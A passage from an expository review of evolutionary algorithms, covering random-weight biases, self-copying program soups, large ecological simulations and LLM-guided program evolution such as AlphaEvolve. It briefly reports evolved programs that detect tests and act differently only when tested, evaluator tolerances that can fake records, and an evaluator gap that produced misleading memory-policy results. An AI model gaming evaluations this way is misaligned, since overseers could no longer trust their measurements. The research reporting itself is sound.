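Lehman also suggests using evolution to find faults before a system is in use. Algorithms that collect varied solutions, like MAP-Elites, could collect varied situations in which a system fails. Anh Nguyen and colleagues had already evolved images that an image-recognition network misidentified with high confidence. Such a search can find failures that nobody foresaw, but someone still has to choose the features that define variety. MAP-Elites found the elbow walk because its grid had a cell for robots whose feet never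 touched the ground.

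## What random weights contain before selection begins, 2001–2026

Watson and Ficici's spinning robots raise the question of how much of an evolved behaviour comes from selection and how much was already common among the networks available for selection. Their controllers have so few settings that one can count them all.

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, describe eight robots in a pen with a lamp in the middle. Each controller has a single input, s, which is 1 if the left light sensor is brighter than the right one and 0 otherwise. The speed of each motor is

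speed = w·s + c

where w and c are whole numbers from −8 to 7. The two motors have four such numbers between them, so there are 16⁴, or 65,536, possible controllers.

The robots evolved without a central computer. Each robot tracked its own energy, which rose when it reached the lamp. Robots with more energy broadcast mutated copies of their weights more often and were less likely to replace their own weights with those received from nearby robots.

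All the controllers' weights started at zero, so at first the robots didn't move. Within 20 minutes the population was reaching the lamp about four times a minute, and it later outperformed robots with a hand-designed controller based on Braitenberg's principle. In many runs the robots converged on what the paper calls looping, in which a robot always turns in the same direction and changes only the radius of its curve.

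### Counting the controllers

Suppose the left and right motors run at 2 and 5 when the right side is brighter, and at 4 and 5 when the left side is brighter. The robot turns left in both cases, but in a wider curve in the second. To steer towards the lamp, the faster motor has to change sides, for example from 5 and 2 to 2 and 5. A count of all the controllers, ignoring any limit on motor speed, gives these shares:

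| Response to the light | Controllers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the same way whichever side is brighter | 45,800 | 69.9% |
| Turns towards the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
| Turns away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
| Does not turn in at least one of the two cases | 6,576 | 10.0% |

Of the 6,580 controllers that turn towards the brighter side, only 2,212 (3.4 per cent of all controllers) drive forwards in both cases, as Braitenberg's vehicle does. Many controllers in the first row never reach the lamp, because to reach it the robot must also get closer with each loop. But if only one in ten did, that tenth would still outnumber the 2,212 by two to one.

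Lehman and colleagues report the larger share of spinning controllers as a finding, but in 2002 Watson and colleagues listed it as one of several explanations for the looping that still needed testing. Others were that mutations might do less harm to looping robots, and that looping might work better because the robots read their light sensors too rarely to steer accurately at high speed.

The results only weakly support the idea that looping worked better. Watson and colleagues compared six evolved runs with six runs of the hand-designed controller, and their test gave a 93.5 per cent probability that the evolved robots were better, slightly below the usual standard of 95 per cent. Also, not all the evolved robots looped.

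### A common behaviour has a head start

If a share q of all genomes produces a certain behaviour, the probability that at least one of N random genomes does so is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. In a starting population of 100, this gives:

| | Common behaviour | Rare behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all genomes | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average number in the starting population | 10 | 0.1 |
| Probability of at least one | 99.997% | 9.5% |

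Suppose the common behaviour scores higher than everything else in the population. If selection repeatedly draws two genomes and copies the better one, the behaviour's share rises from 10 to about 97 per cent in five generations. If every generation consisted of 100 new random genomes, the rare behaviour would take between ten and eleven generations on average to appear.

In an evolving population, new genomes are mutated copies of survivors, so the chance of finding the rare behaviour depends on how many mutations of the surviving genomes produce it. That number may be higher or lower than the behaviour's share of all genomes suggests. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, studied this with a random model and a model of RNA folding. In both, the probability that a mutation produced a given form was roughly proportional to the share of genomes that produced it, although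 the RNA model also showed other patterns. The effect is now known by the paper's title.

### Why simple outputs can have large shares

It is rarely possible to count every genome, but a result from information theory limits the shares. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, as development turns a genome into a body. They propose the bound

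P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

P(x) is the probability that a random input produces the output x, and the sign ≲ means "at most about". K(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. No general method can compute this length exactly, so researchers usually estimate it by how far a compression program can shorten x. The constants a and b depend on the procedure but not on x. Dingle and colleagues estimate a by dividing the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs by the highest complexity among those outputs. They assume b is about 0 unless they have data to set it.

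With a = 1 and b = 0, at most about one input in 1,000 can produce a particular output of 10 bits, and at most about one in a million can produce a particular output of 20 bits.

The bound follows from a way of encoding outputs. Anyone who knows the procedure can run it on every input, count how often each output appears, and give the most frequent outputs the shortest code words. A standard method gives an output with probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂P bits, so an output that a quarter of the inputs produce needs only 3 bits. The procedure and the code word are together enough to reconstruct the output. If the procedure itself has a short description, adding a short code word gives a short description of the output, so an output without a short description cannot be frequent.

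The procedure must also be nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Finally, it must not produce many outputs like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but ordinary compression cannot shorten. As a check, Dingle and colleagues tested a procedure based on a large table of random numbers, which has no short description. Some outputs were far more frequent than others, but the frequent ones were not the simple ones.

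The bound sets only a maximum probability for each output, so a simple output can still be rare. A random input may also be more likely to produce a complex output than a simple one, because there can be so many complex outputs.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) applies the bound to neural networks, treating the weights as inputs and the functions they compute as outputs. It argues that networks should show the same bias towards simplicity, but calls the condition about π-like outputs perhaps the least understood.

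For an agent with a body, the output would be a record of its behaviour. A looping robot's record of turns repeats one word, such as "left", while a steering robot's record varies with the lamp's position. The bound on how common a behaviour can be is therefore higher for looping than for steering. It is equally high for robots that circle without ever approaching the lamp, so it cannot be used to predict which behaviours are useful.

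### Seventeen shapes out of thirteen million

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, tested how such a bias affects evolution. In their model, genomes describe square tiles whose sides stick to one another, so the tiles assemble themselves into larger shapes. All 13,079,255 possible shapes made of exactly 16 tiles shared the highest fitness.

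Only 17 of the possible 16-tile shapes have the highest degrees of symmetry and look the same after a quarter turn. These made up about 30 per cent of the evolutionary outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection explains why the populations evolved shapes of 16 tiles, but not why so many were symmetrical. A symmetrical shape repeats its parts and needs fewer kinds of connection, so more genomes produce it. When Johnston and colleagues sampled 100 million random genomes, the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those in the evolutionary runs.

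Such a bias can easily determine the result when fitness is equal. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, also tested unequal fitness, using the biomorphs that Richard Dawkins invented for his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. A biomorph is a branching figure that a program draws from a genome of nine whole numbers. The range studied contains about 46 million genomes, which produce about 10 million different figures. Some figures can each be produced by about 100,000 genomes, but about nine million can be produced by only two each.

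Much of this difference comes from the ninth number, which sets how many stages of growth the program draws. With few stages, some of the other numbers have no effect on the figure. Each of these can take seven values, so every unused number means seven times as many genomes produce the same figure.

In one simulation, Martin and colleagues gave all but three figures zero fitness. The three were the starting figure, a fitter one with many genomes, and a third that was fitter still but had few. For a range of fitness values, the second figure took over the population first, though a mutation might later produce the third, which could replace it. The simulation gave evolution no route through other figures.

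Martin and colleagues note that most of the figures Dawkins shows in his book are complex, and that about two genomes produce each one. This leaves no bias among them, so the share of genomes producing each figure cannot explain why one evolved instead of another. Dawkins reached particular figures by choosing the parents himself.

### Random networks that could already play

In 2017 Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber tested how well neural networks with random weights could play Atari games. They generated networks with more than four million weights each and kept the best, without copying or mutating any. This random search scored higher than DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, on 3 of 13 games. In Frostbite, where a character hops between ice floes, the search took less than an hour to find a network that scored 3,620 points, while DQN averaged 797 after at least a week of training.

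A genetic algorithm that started from random networks did better than random search, so selection still contributed. The Frostbite network was the best of a large number, so it is weak evidence of how a typical random network behaves. But finding it shows that useful behaviour can be common enough to find by sampling, even among networks with millions of weights.

Adam Gaier and David Ha asked in 2019 how much of a behaviour could come from a network's wiring alone. They evolved the connections while giving every connection in a network the same weight, and tested each network with several values of that weight. One task was to swing a pole upright from a moving cart and balance it. For comparison, they used a network with conventional wiring that had not evolved:

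| Weights | Score with evolved wiring | Score with conventional wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A separate random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value shared by all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best shared value | 723 | 8 |
| A separate trained value for each connection | 932 | 918 |

The evolved wiring worked fairly well with an untrained shared weight. The networks tolerated changes to that weight's value, but the score collapsed when each connection had its own random value (first row), which changed the relations between the weights. The networks were also not free of selection, which had produced their wiring.

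### Small changes to large trained networks

The share of genomes that are useful can be quite different near a trained network than among random genomes. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used an evolution strategy to improve language models with billions of weights. They used only about 30 randomly altered copies in each round, far fewer than the Q*bert experiment used for its much smaller network.

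Yulu Gan and Phillip Isola reported in 2026 that many small random changes to a large trained model each improve it at some task, but that such changes are rare for small models. They tried many random changes, kept the best and combined the resulting models' answers by vote. This method was competitive with standard methods of further training.

Both results depend on the earlier training, which used enormous amounts of data. If 1 per cent of the changes around a trained model help with a task, 30 copies have a 26 per cent chance of including at least one. If the share is one in a million, the chance is about 0.003 per cent. An evolution strategy can also combine many slight differences in score, so no single copy has to improve much.

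### Starting weights that learn faster

Evolution can also prepare a network to learn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025) trained every network in a population and selected those that performed best after training. As in Ackley and Littman's world, the offspring inherited mutated copies of the starting weights, not the trained ones.

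In one task, networks learned which attributes belonged to which items, including plants, birds and fish. Without evolution, a network needed an average of 1,597 rounds of training to reach the required accuracy. After 4,000 generations of evolution, the average was 148. Before training, the evolved networks performed no better than those at the start of the run, so testing them only at that point would have missed the improvement.

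In another task, a network with the evolved starting weights balanced a pole for an average of 5 time steps, about as long as an untrained network, while fully trained networks reached the maximum of 1,000. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez gave the networks the same random situations, the evolved network pushed in the same direction as the trained ones, left or right, more often than expected by chance.

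The saving in training excludes the training of a whole population in each of the thousands of earlier generations. The comparison with unevolved networks also does not show how much of the gain came from selection. Repeated random mutations tend to make weights larger, and the size of the starting weights can affect how fast a network learns. A population with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents would separate the effect of selection from that of mutation.

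### Different networks, similar performance

Repeated runs often end with different networks that perform equally well, as the small parameter overlap in the prey study suggested. One reason is that many sets of weights produce the same behaviour. If a network has five inner neurons, swapping two of them along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network does. The five neurons can be ordered in 120 ways (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and different random starts may be closer to different versions of the same network.

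A different start is not even necessary. Jetten (2020), in *The Evolution of Mechanisms for Making Fitness-Relevant Decisions*, evolved populations of 1,000 agents whose weights all began at zero. Each agent rated ten places by the formula

rating = w₁·food + w₂·predators

and settled in the place with the highest rating. Only the ratio of the weights affects this choice, provided their signs stay the same. An agent with weights of 1 and −1 always chooses the same place as one with 3 and −3, so neutral drift can move a population between them.

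Selection was also weak among ratios that did lead to different choices. The best value of w₂/w₁ was slightly below −1. Agents with nearby ratios chose a worse place in about one case in ten, and typically lost about 0.5 on a fitness scale from 0 to 10. Mutation therefore kept a wide range of ratios in the population, and repeated runs produced considerably different networks.

Whether two networks are equivalent depends on the task. Jetten also let agents inspect one place at a time and decide whether to stay, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−rating)). If the first agent rates a place at 1 and the second rates it at 3, the first has a 73 per cent chance of staying and the second a 95 per cent chance. Selection can act on this difference, although the two agents behaved identically when they saw all ten places at once.

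### When the starting point decides

Selection can erase the effects of a random start if it consistently favours one behaviour and small improvements lead to it from most starting points. In the two-colour example, a preference for red spreads through almost any random population. Watson's robots started with weights of zero and learned to find the lamp, and Thompson's tone detector evolved from a circuit with constant output.

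The starting weights matter more if several outcomes are equally good, or if the first one to spread blocks the others. For example, in some populations Floreano's cloned robots kept signalling at the poison, although signalling at the food worked better. The starting weights also matter more in short runs, because selection has less time to replace an early success with something better.

Repeating a run from different random weights shows how much the outcome varies, but not why one outcome is common. Selection may favour that behaviour, or most successful genomes may produce it. Johnston and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing evolved shapes with random samples. The same test would work for the light-seeking robots. Researchers could run a random sample of the 65,536 controllers, count how many reach the lamp by looping and how many by steering, and compare the ratio with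 the outcomes of repeated evolutionary runs. If looping were much more common among the evolved robots than among the successful random ones, its large share of the controllers would not fully explain why it evolves so often.

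## Large populations with no stated goal, 2024–2026

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison between evolution and random sampling for self-copying programs, in a system with no fitness function. The researchers started with random bytes, rather than a hand-written ancestor like those of Tierra and Avida, to see whether a self-copying program would appear.

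### Self-copiers from random code

The "primordial soup" contains 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, written in a minimal language called BFF. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a random program contains 2.5 instructions on average. The instructions move two pointers, add or subtract 1, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and mark loops.

In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair end to end and runs the 128 bytes as one program. It then cuts the result in half and returns both halves to the soup. Code and data share the same memory, so programs can overwrite themselves and each other. A program that copies its 64 bytes over its partner leaves two copies of itself. But if it comes second in the pair, its partner's code runs first and may overwrite it.

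A soup full of copies compresses much better than random bytes, which allowed the researchers to detect takeovers. They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

| Starting conditions | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random programs, with mutation | 16,000 | about 40% |
| Random programs, no mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random programs, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
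| The same, plus one hand-written self-copier | 128 | 22% |

Self-copiers can arise without mutation (second row), which surprised the researchers. Few soups contained one from the start (last two rows). If about a fifth of self-copiers take over, the three takeovers in 1,000 short runs suggest that only about 14 of those soups contained one at or soon after the start. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

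### First appearance and takeover

Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, have since revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, they built a detector that runs a program repeatedly next to random bytes and checks whether most of the program's bytes survive the copying. This let them record the first self-copier in a soup even if it soon died out. They then counted how many random, non-interacting programs they had to test before finding a self-copier.

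| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interacting soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, as frequent as those the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 makes exact copying easier because a pointer 64 places ahead of the other points to the same position in the partner program.

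Interaction was about six times faster than sampling all byte values equally, but slower than sampling that favoured instructions. For the two best sampling recipes, someone who knew the language had to choose the bytes. Sampling also replaces whole programs, while the soup changes only one or two bytes in 100 per interaction. When Knierim and colleagues changed one byte in 200 at a time, the search took 950 million programs with equally likely values and 1.9 million with the best recipe. The 2024 conclusion therefore holds when interaction is compared with plain mutation, but interaction is not an especially powerful way to find self-copiers. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza had also found self-copying programs by random search in the language Lisp.

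Interaction is still necessary for a takeover, because a program that never meets another cannot copy itself into it. When Knierim and colleagues also limited how far the soup could build longer strings from copied pieces, self-copiers still appeared but did not take over.

The programming language also affects whether self-copiers emerge. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program, and about 512 programs in a random soup of 131,072 start with that byte. Self-copiers took over nearly all soups within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write had 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, about one random 25-byte string in 10⁶⁰ would be a self-copier. Neither version produced self-copiers from random code in billions of executions, although hand-written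 ones spread quickly.

### A beach that filled with food

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) studied the same mode of selection in agents that have to find food. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they simulated populations of over 60,000 agents on grids of up to 1,024 × 1,024 cells. The agents received no reward and did not learn during their lives.

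Each agent has its own neural controller with roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights, depending on its sensors. The first agents have random weights. A child inherits its parent's weights, each changed by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Agents need water, energy and biomass. Every action uses water and energy, and energy slowly grows back on uneaten biomass. An agent can reproduce only if it has enough spare biomass for its child. Total biomass never changes, and a dead agent's biomass stays in the cell where it died.

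This last rule led to extinction in a typical run of a world called Beach, on a 256 × 256 grid. Agents could sense their own condition and the contents of their own cell, but not direction. After 5,000 steps, all the original agents on land had died of thirst, while those in the water had multiplied. Some of these later strayed onto land, could not find their way back and died there. Each death moved biomass from the water to the land, so the water could support fewer agents. By step 125,000 almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

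In a similar run, the agents also had a compass. The population again shrank at first, but around step 150,000 some agents began to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived until the run ended at two million steps.

The controllers have no memory, but their inputs include the amount of water the agent is carrying. A simple rule would therefore be enough for these trips: walk inland when carrying plenty of water, and towards the sea when carrying little. An agent without a compass could not follow this rule, because it cannot tell which way is inland.

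### Results by world size

Bejjani and colleagues ran five sizes of Beach with four random seeds each. They counted a run as successful if the uneaten biomass on land fell at least 10 per cent below an earlier peak. The table shows when this fall began in each run with a compass:

| Grid | Agents at start | Start of the fall, by seed (thousands of steps) | Size of the fall | Extinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
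| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 35, 90, 40, 60 | 11–16% | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 105, 50, 30, 45 | 14–33% | 0 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 145, 50, 55, 90 | 35–49% | 0 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 105, never, 50, 20 | 51–73% | 1 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | never, 70, 10, never | 78–85% | 3 of 4 |

Success was more reliable in large worlds but meant less, because the biomass there first fell by only a small share. The seeds only label the runs, since rounding differences in the graphics processors can make two runs with the same seed diverge.

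Of 20 populations whose agents had no compass, only one collected the biomass, and it was in one of the four largest worlds. The populations in those four worlds survived, but all 16 in the smaller worlds died out. Those on the 128 × 128 grids died out within 90,000 steps, while those on the 512 × 512 grids lasted 280,000 to 1,085,000 steps.

Success also depended on the shape of the land. On 512 × 512 grids, all four populations with a compass succeeded on an island and on an isthmus, but only two did around a lake and three along a channel. Bejjani and colleagues suggest this is because an agent on an island or isthmus can always reach water by walking straight east or west.

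### Sight and attack

In a second experiment, the world was all ocean and agents could attack each other. Some populations could see an area of 7 × 7 cells around each agent, while others were blind but otherwise the same. The table gives averages over four runs:

| Grid | Agents | Population | Moving | Eating | Attacking | Kills per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Sighted | 63,198 | 29% | 50% | 1.5% | 0.73 |
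| 1,024 × 1,024 | Blind | 22,788 | 42% | 39% | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | Sighted | 16,345 | 26% | 53% | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 512 × 512 | Blind | 7,323 | 42% | 40% | 4.5% | 0.38 |

Sighted agents moved less, ate more and maintained much larger populations than blind agents, which is good evidence that they used sight to find food. Results with a view of only 3 × 3 cells were closer to those of blind agents, while a 9 × 9 view was about as good as 7 × 7.

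The evidence that they hunted by sight is weaker. Bejjani and colleagues describe the average of about 0.75 kills per attack as a successful kill rate of 75 per cent, but one attack kills every agent in a square of 3 × 3 cells. Four attacks that kill three agents, none, none and none also average 0.75, although only one of them succeeds. One blind population on a 256 × 256 grid averaged 1.07 kills per attack.

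Bejjani and colleagues acknowledge confounding factors, since blind populations sometimes had high kill rates too. They saw that this sometimes happened when agents had gathered in dense clusters, where an attack needs no aim. Sighted agents almost never formed such clusters, which may mean that they had evolved to avoid each other.

Population density may also explain some of the difference in kills. On the 512 × 512 grids, if agents were evenly spread, a square of nine cells would contain an average of 0.56 sighted agents or 0.25 blind ones, so attacks at random moments would produce much of the difference. This estimate is rough because the agents are not evenly spread. A better test would replace a sighted agent's view with another agent's and see whether its attacks became less deadly.

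### What remains specified without a goal

Bejjani and colleagues gave no reward for collecting biomass, but they made it necessary for reproduction. They also chose the resources each action used up, the damage from ageing, the sensors and the nine available actions. They did not specify the trips inland and back, or how an agent should decide when to turn round.

Several of these choices strongly affected the results. With a compass, 17 of the 20 Beach populations collected the biomass, compared with one of 20 without one. When an attack did only half the damage needed to kill a healthy agent, agents attacked less often and populations grew larger. Very small or very large mutations led to extinction.

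Rules that keep a population going can also replace a fitness function. In *Genesis*, Sharma (2026) removed the fitness function from an evolving population in 12 runs. Evolutionary activity continued in seven, but a measure of complexity levelled off in all of them. The system still favours agents that use energy efficiently, acquire resources and interact stably. It also adjusts its constraints to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable, and reintroduces stored genomes when novelty falls too low. Without either of these last two mechanisms, the share of failed runs rose from 42 per cent to over 90 per cent.

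### New behaviour or longer survival

Bejjani and colleagues report that some behaviours appear only in sufficiently large worlds, and compare this to AI models gaining new abilities as they grow. This claim is too strong for collecting biomass with a compass, because two of the four smallest populations did it. Larger populations may find the same behaviour more reliably because they survive longer and produce more mutants. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, gives a similar explanation in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), saying that a larger population is less likely to be wiped out early and has more time to recover. His team is now working on larger worlds that run on several graphics processors.

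Other experiments support this explanation. The number of agents at the start had no clear effect on a 256 × 256 grid, because populations that started with 128 or 8,192 agents soon reached similar sizes. But more initial biomass on the same grid supported larger populations, which collected biomass more reliably and died out less often.

Bejjani and colleagues also ran 64 worlds of 128 × 128 cells and 32 of 512 × 512, both with and without a compass. In a statistical model of these runs, the extinction rate in the larger worlds was 4 per cent of that in the smaller ones, and the rate at which populations began to collect biomass was six times as high. One sentence in the paper contradicts this result by stating that populations began sooner in small worlds. The paper also does not specify whether worlds were removed from the calculation when their populations died out. If they were not,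 the sixfold difference may partly reflect better survival in large worlds rather than faster discovery.

Bejjani and colleagues tested whether a large world behaves like an average of small ones by comparing four worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 and 64 of 128 × 128. Each set had the same total area and number of initial agents. When agents had a compass, populations succeeded in all four of the largest worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the smallest, where many died out. The researchers concluded that scale changes the underlying dynamics.

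This test rules out simple averaging, but not the possibility that a behaviour appears in one part of a large world and spreads to the rest. Half of the 64 × 64 worlds in the first experiment succeeded. If a larger world needs only one successful part of that size, a 128 × 128 world should succeed about 94 per cent of the time, and a 256 × 256 world almost always. Three of the four 128 × 128 worlds succeeded, as did all four worlds at each larger size.

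Some results with other neural controllers are harder to explain this way. Populations with very small controllers all died out on 256 × 256 grids but consistently collected biomass on 512 × 512 grids, which Bejjani and colleagues describe as surprising. Counted as four failures on the small grids and four successes on the large ones, this result would occur at most 8 per cent of the time if each large grid behaved like four independent small ones. They suggest that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large grid, so more variety survives. This is plausible, but four runs per size are too few to establish it.

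### When a larger population did worse

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from a larger soup of programs, that variety can matter more than numbers. The experiment started with 524,288 (2¹⁹) random 32-byte programs in the machine code of the Z80, a real processor. It divided them among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate. Programs that passed a test on three inputs were more likely to interact with others. This soup therefore had a stated goal, but the programs still had to copy themselves.

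The first self-copiers to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later, programs that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves replaced them and had room for calculations. This also happened without tasks, but more slowly.

In another experiment, the researchers penalised programs for running too long during the test. Most populations evolved to stop as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, programs detected the test from their input, which was zero in interactions but usually not in the test. They stopped early only in the test, much as Ofria's organisms in Avida had stopped replicating when tested.

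Cicala and colleagues then compared different ways of dividing the population. Programs in completely separate niches solved nothing harder than linear functions. When 5 per cent of interactions drew a partner from the whole population, solutions to easier tasks could spread and become starting points for harder ones, and the programs solved many more tasks. At 50 per cent, they solved fewer than at 5 per cent. In a separate run for each task, the researchers gave that task to all 524,288 programs, 32 times as many as in one niche. Across these runs, the programs solved at most 15 of the easiest tasks, even when partly correct answers also earned more interactions.

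## Evolution of programs with language models, 2023–2026

In these digital soups, mutation changed bytes without regard to what they did in the program. Researchers have also evolved programs using variations written by large language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, including program code. The model receives an existing program with a request to improve it and returns an edited version. An evaluator then scores the new version, and selection works as in other evolutionary algorithms with a fitness function.

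A language model usually writes code that runs, and it can make several changes at once that only work together, such as introducing a variable and using it in three places. It can also use more information than a score. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, evolved Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft, using about 45 model calls per run. Two methods that mainly showed the model earlier programs reached average rewards of 9.1 and 6.2. A third, which also described how earlier attempts had failed and gave hints about the task, reached 66.6. Each figure is an average over only five runs, and the third method's standard deviation was 56, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

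With about 200 calls, the third method produced a 59-line program that landed successfully in 70 per cent of attempts. The program has separate rules for three ranges of height. In the highest range, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set speed. Anyone who reads code can see these rules, whereas finding the command neuron in an evolved neural controller took experiments on single neurons.

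### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

The method became known through FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) credits FunSearch with better rules for packing items into bins and with large cap sets that beat the best known bounds. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges.

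FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a small language model. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a successor that evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples from stronger models. The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, and marks the parts of the program that may change. The system then repeats this cycle:

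1. It picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, along with some others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and the user's instructions.
3. The language model replies with a list of edits, each consisting of some lines to find and the lines that should replace them.
4. The system applies the edits to a copy of the parent.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. To save time, it can start with easy tests and drop programs that do badly on them.
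6. The system stores the program and its scores in the database.

In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the parent is a program that trains an image-classification network to 86.2 per cent accuracy. The language model proposes enlarging the network to capture more complex features and adding a standard technique to stop the larger network from overfitting. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce two changes that fit together like this. The model's reasons for an edit do not affect the score, so a well-argued change that lowers accuracy still fails.

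### Searching for programs that search

For many of the problems that people give AlphaEvolve, the solution is a mathematical object, not a program. One example is a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no closed loops of three or four links. An ordinary search would add and remove links one at a time. With 1,225 possible links, there are 2¹²²⁵ possible networks. Most of them have no short description, but the best one, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has one.

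Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* that searching among programs that build mathematical objects favours simple, structured objects. The argument resembles the one about random genomes, in which a large share of genomes can produce the same output only if that output has a short description.

This approach is inefficient when objects are quick to score, because one call to a language model takes far longer than scoring one object. Georgiev and colleagues therefore usually evolved programs that search for a good object. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the model can then lead to millions of trials. Programs that searched broadly tended to do well early in a run, and programs that made fine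 adjustments tended to do well later. This pattern arose because the object that programs had to improve kept getting better, although the evaluator was not designed to produce it.

The strongest model was not always the best source of variation. On a fairly simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as one that cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the cheap model cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that occasionally used a weaker model sometimes did better than runs that used only strong ones. Georgiev and colleagues think weaker models add variety, even if their ideas are worse on average.

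### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a new way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products, so the standard method needs 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is also a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7, or 49, multiplications.

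AlphaEvolve evolved a search program that found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's algorithm uses. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm in this setting in 56 years. The saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks of larger matrices. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes 49⁵ (about 282 million) multiplications with the old method and 48⁵ (about 255 million) with the new one.

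The researchers had asked for fewer multiplications, so only the success and how it was reached were unanticipated. The result is safe from most of the faults described in earlier sections because anyone can check it without trusting the evaluator, by multiplying out the 48 products to confirm that they give the right answer.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in about 20 per cent. Georgiev and colleagues later tried it on 67 problems and reported several improvements and some failures. They concede that human experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google also uses algorithms that the system optimised in critical parts of its infrastructure.

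### What the evaluator has to check

Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve stress the importance of the evaluator, or verifier. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of evaluator critical to the system's performance and the quality of the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in various fields spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" among the tasks left to the mathematician.

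That last paper also gives an example of careful design, in a task of packing equal circles. The evolved program proposes only the centres and the evaluator computes the radius, so a program cannot score well by reporting a false radius. The evaluator can also deduct a small penalty when the result is numerically unstable.

When records differ by very little, an evolved program could appear to set one just by using up the tolerance of an otherwise sound checker. A common test problem is to place 26 circles without overlap in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, give 2.6340 as the best human result and 2.6358 as AlphaEvolve's. Because computers round numbers, a checker may have to tolerate tiny overlaps. If it tolerates overlaps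 of up to 0.00014, every radius in the human packing can grow by 0.00007, which adds 0.0018 to the sum and makes up the whole difference.

### The policies that kept everything

A much larger gap in an evaluator produced misleading results in an attempt to reduce the memory used by language models. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word). For long texts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' results to keep.

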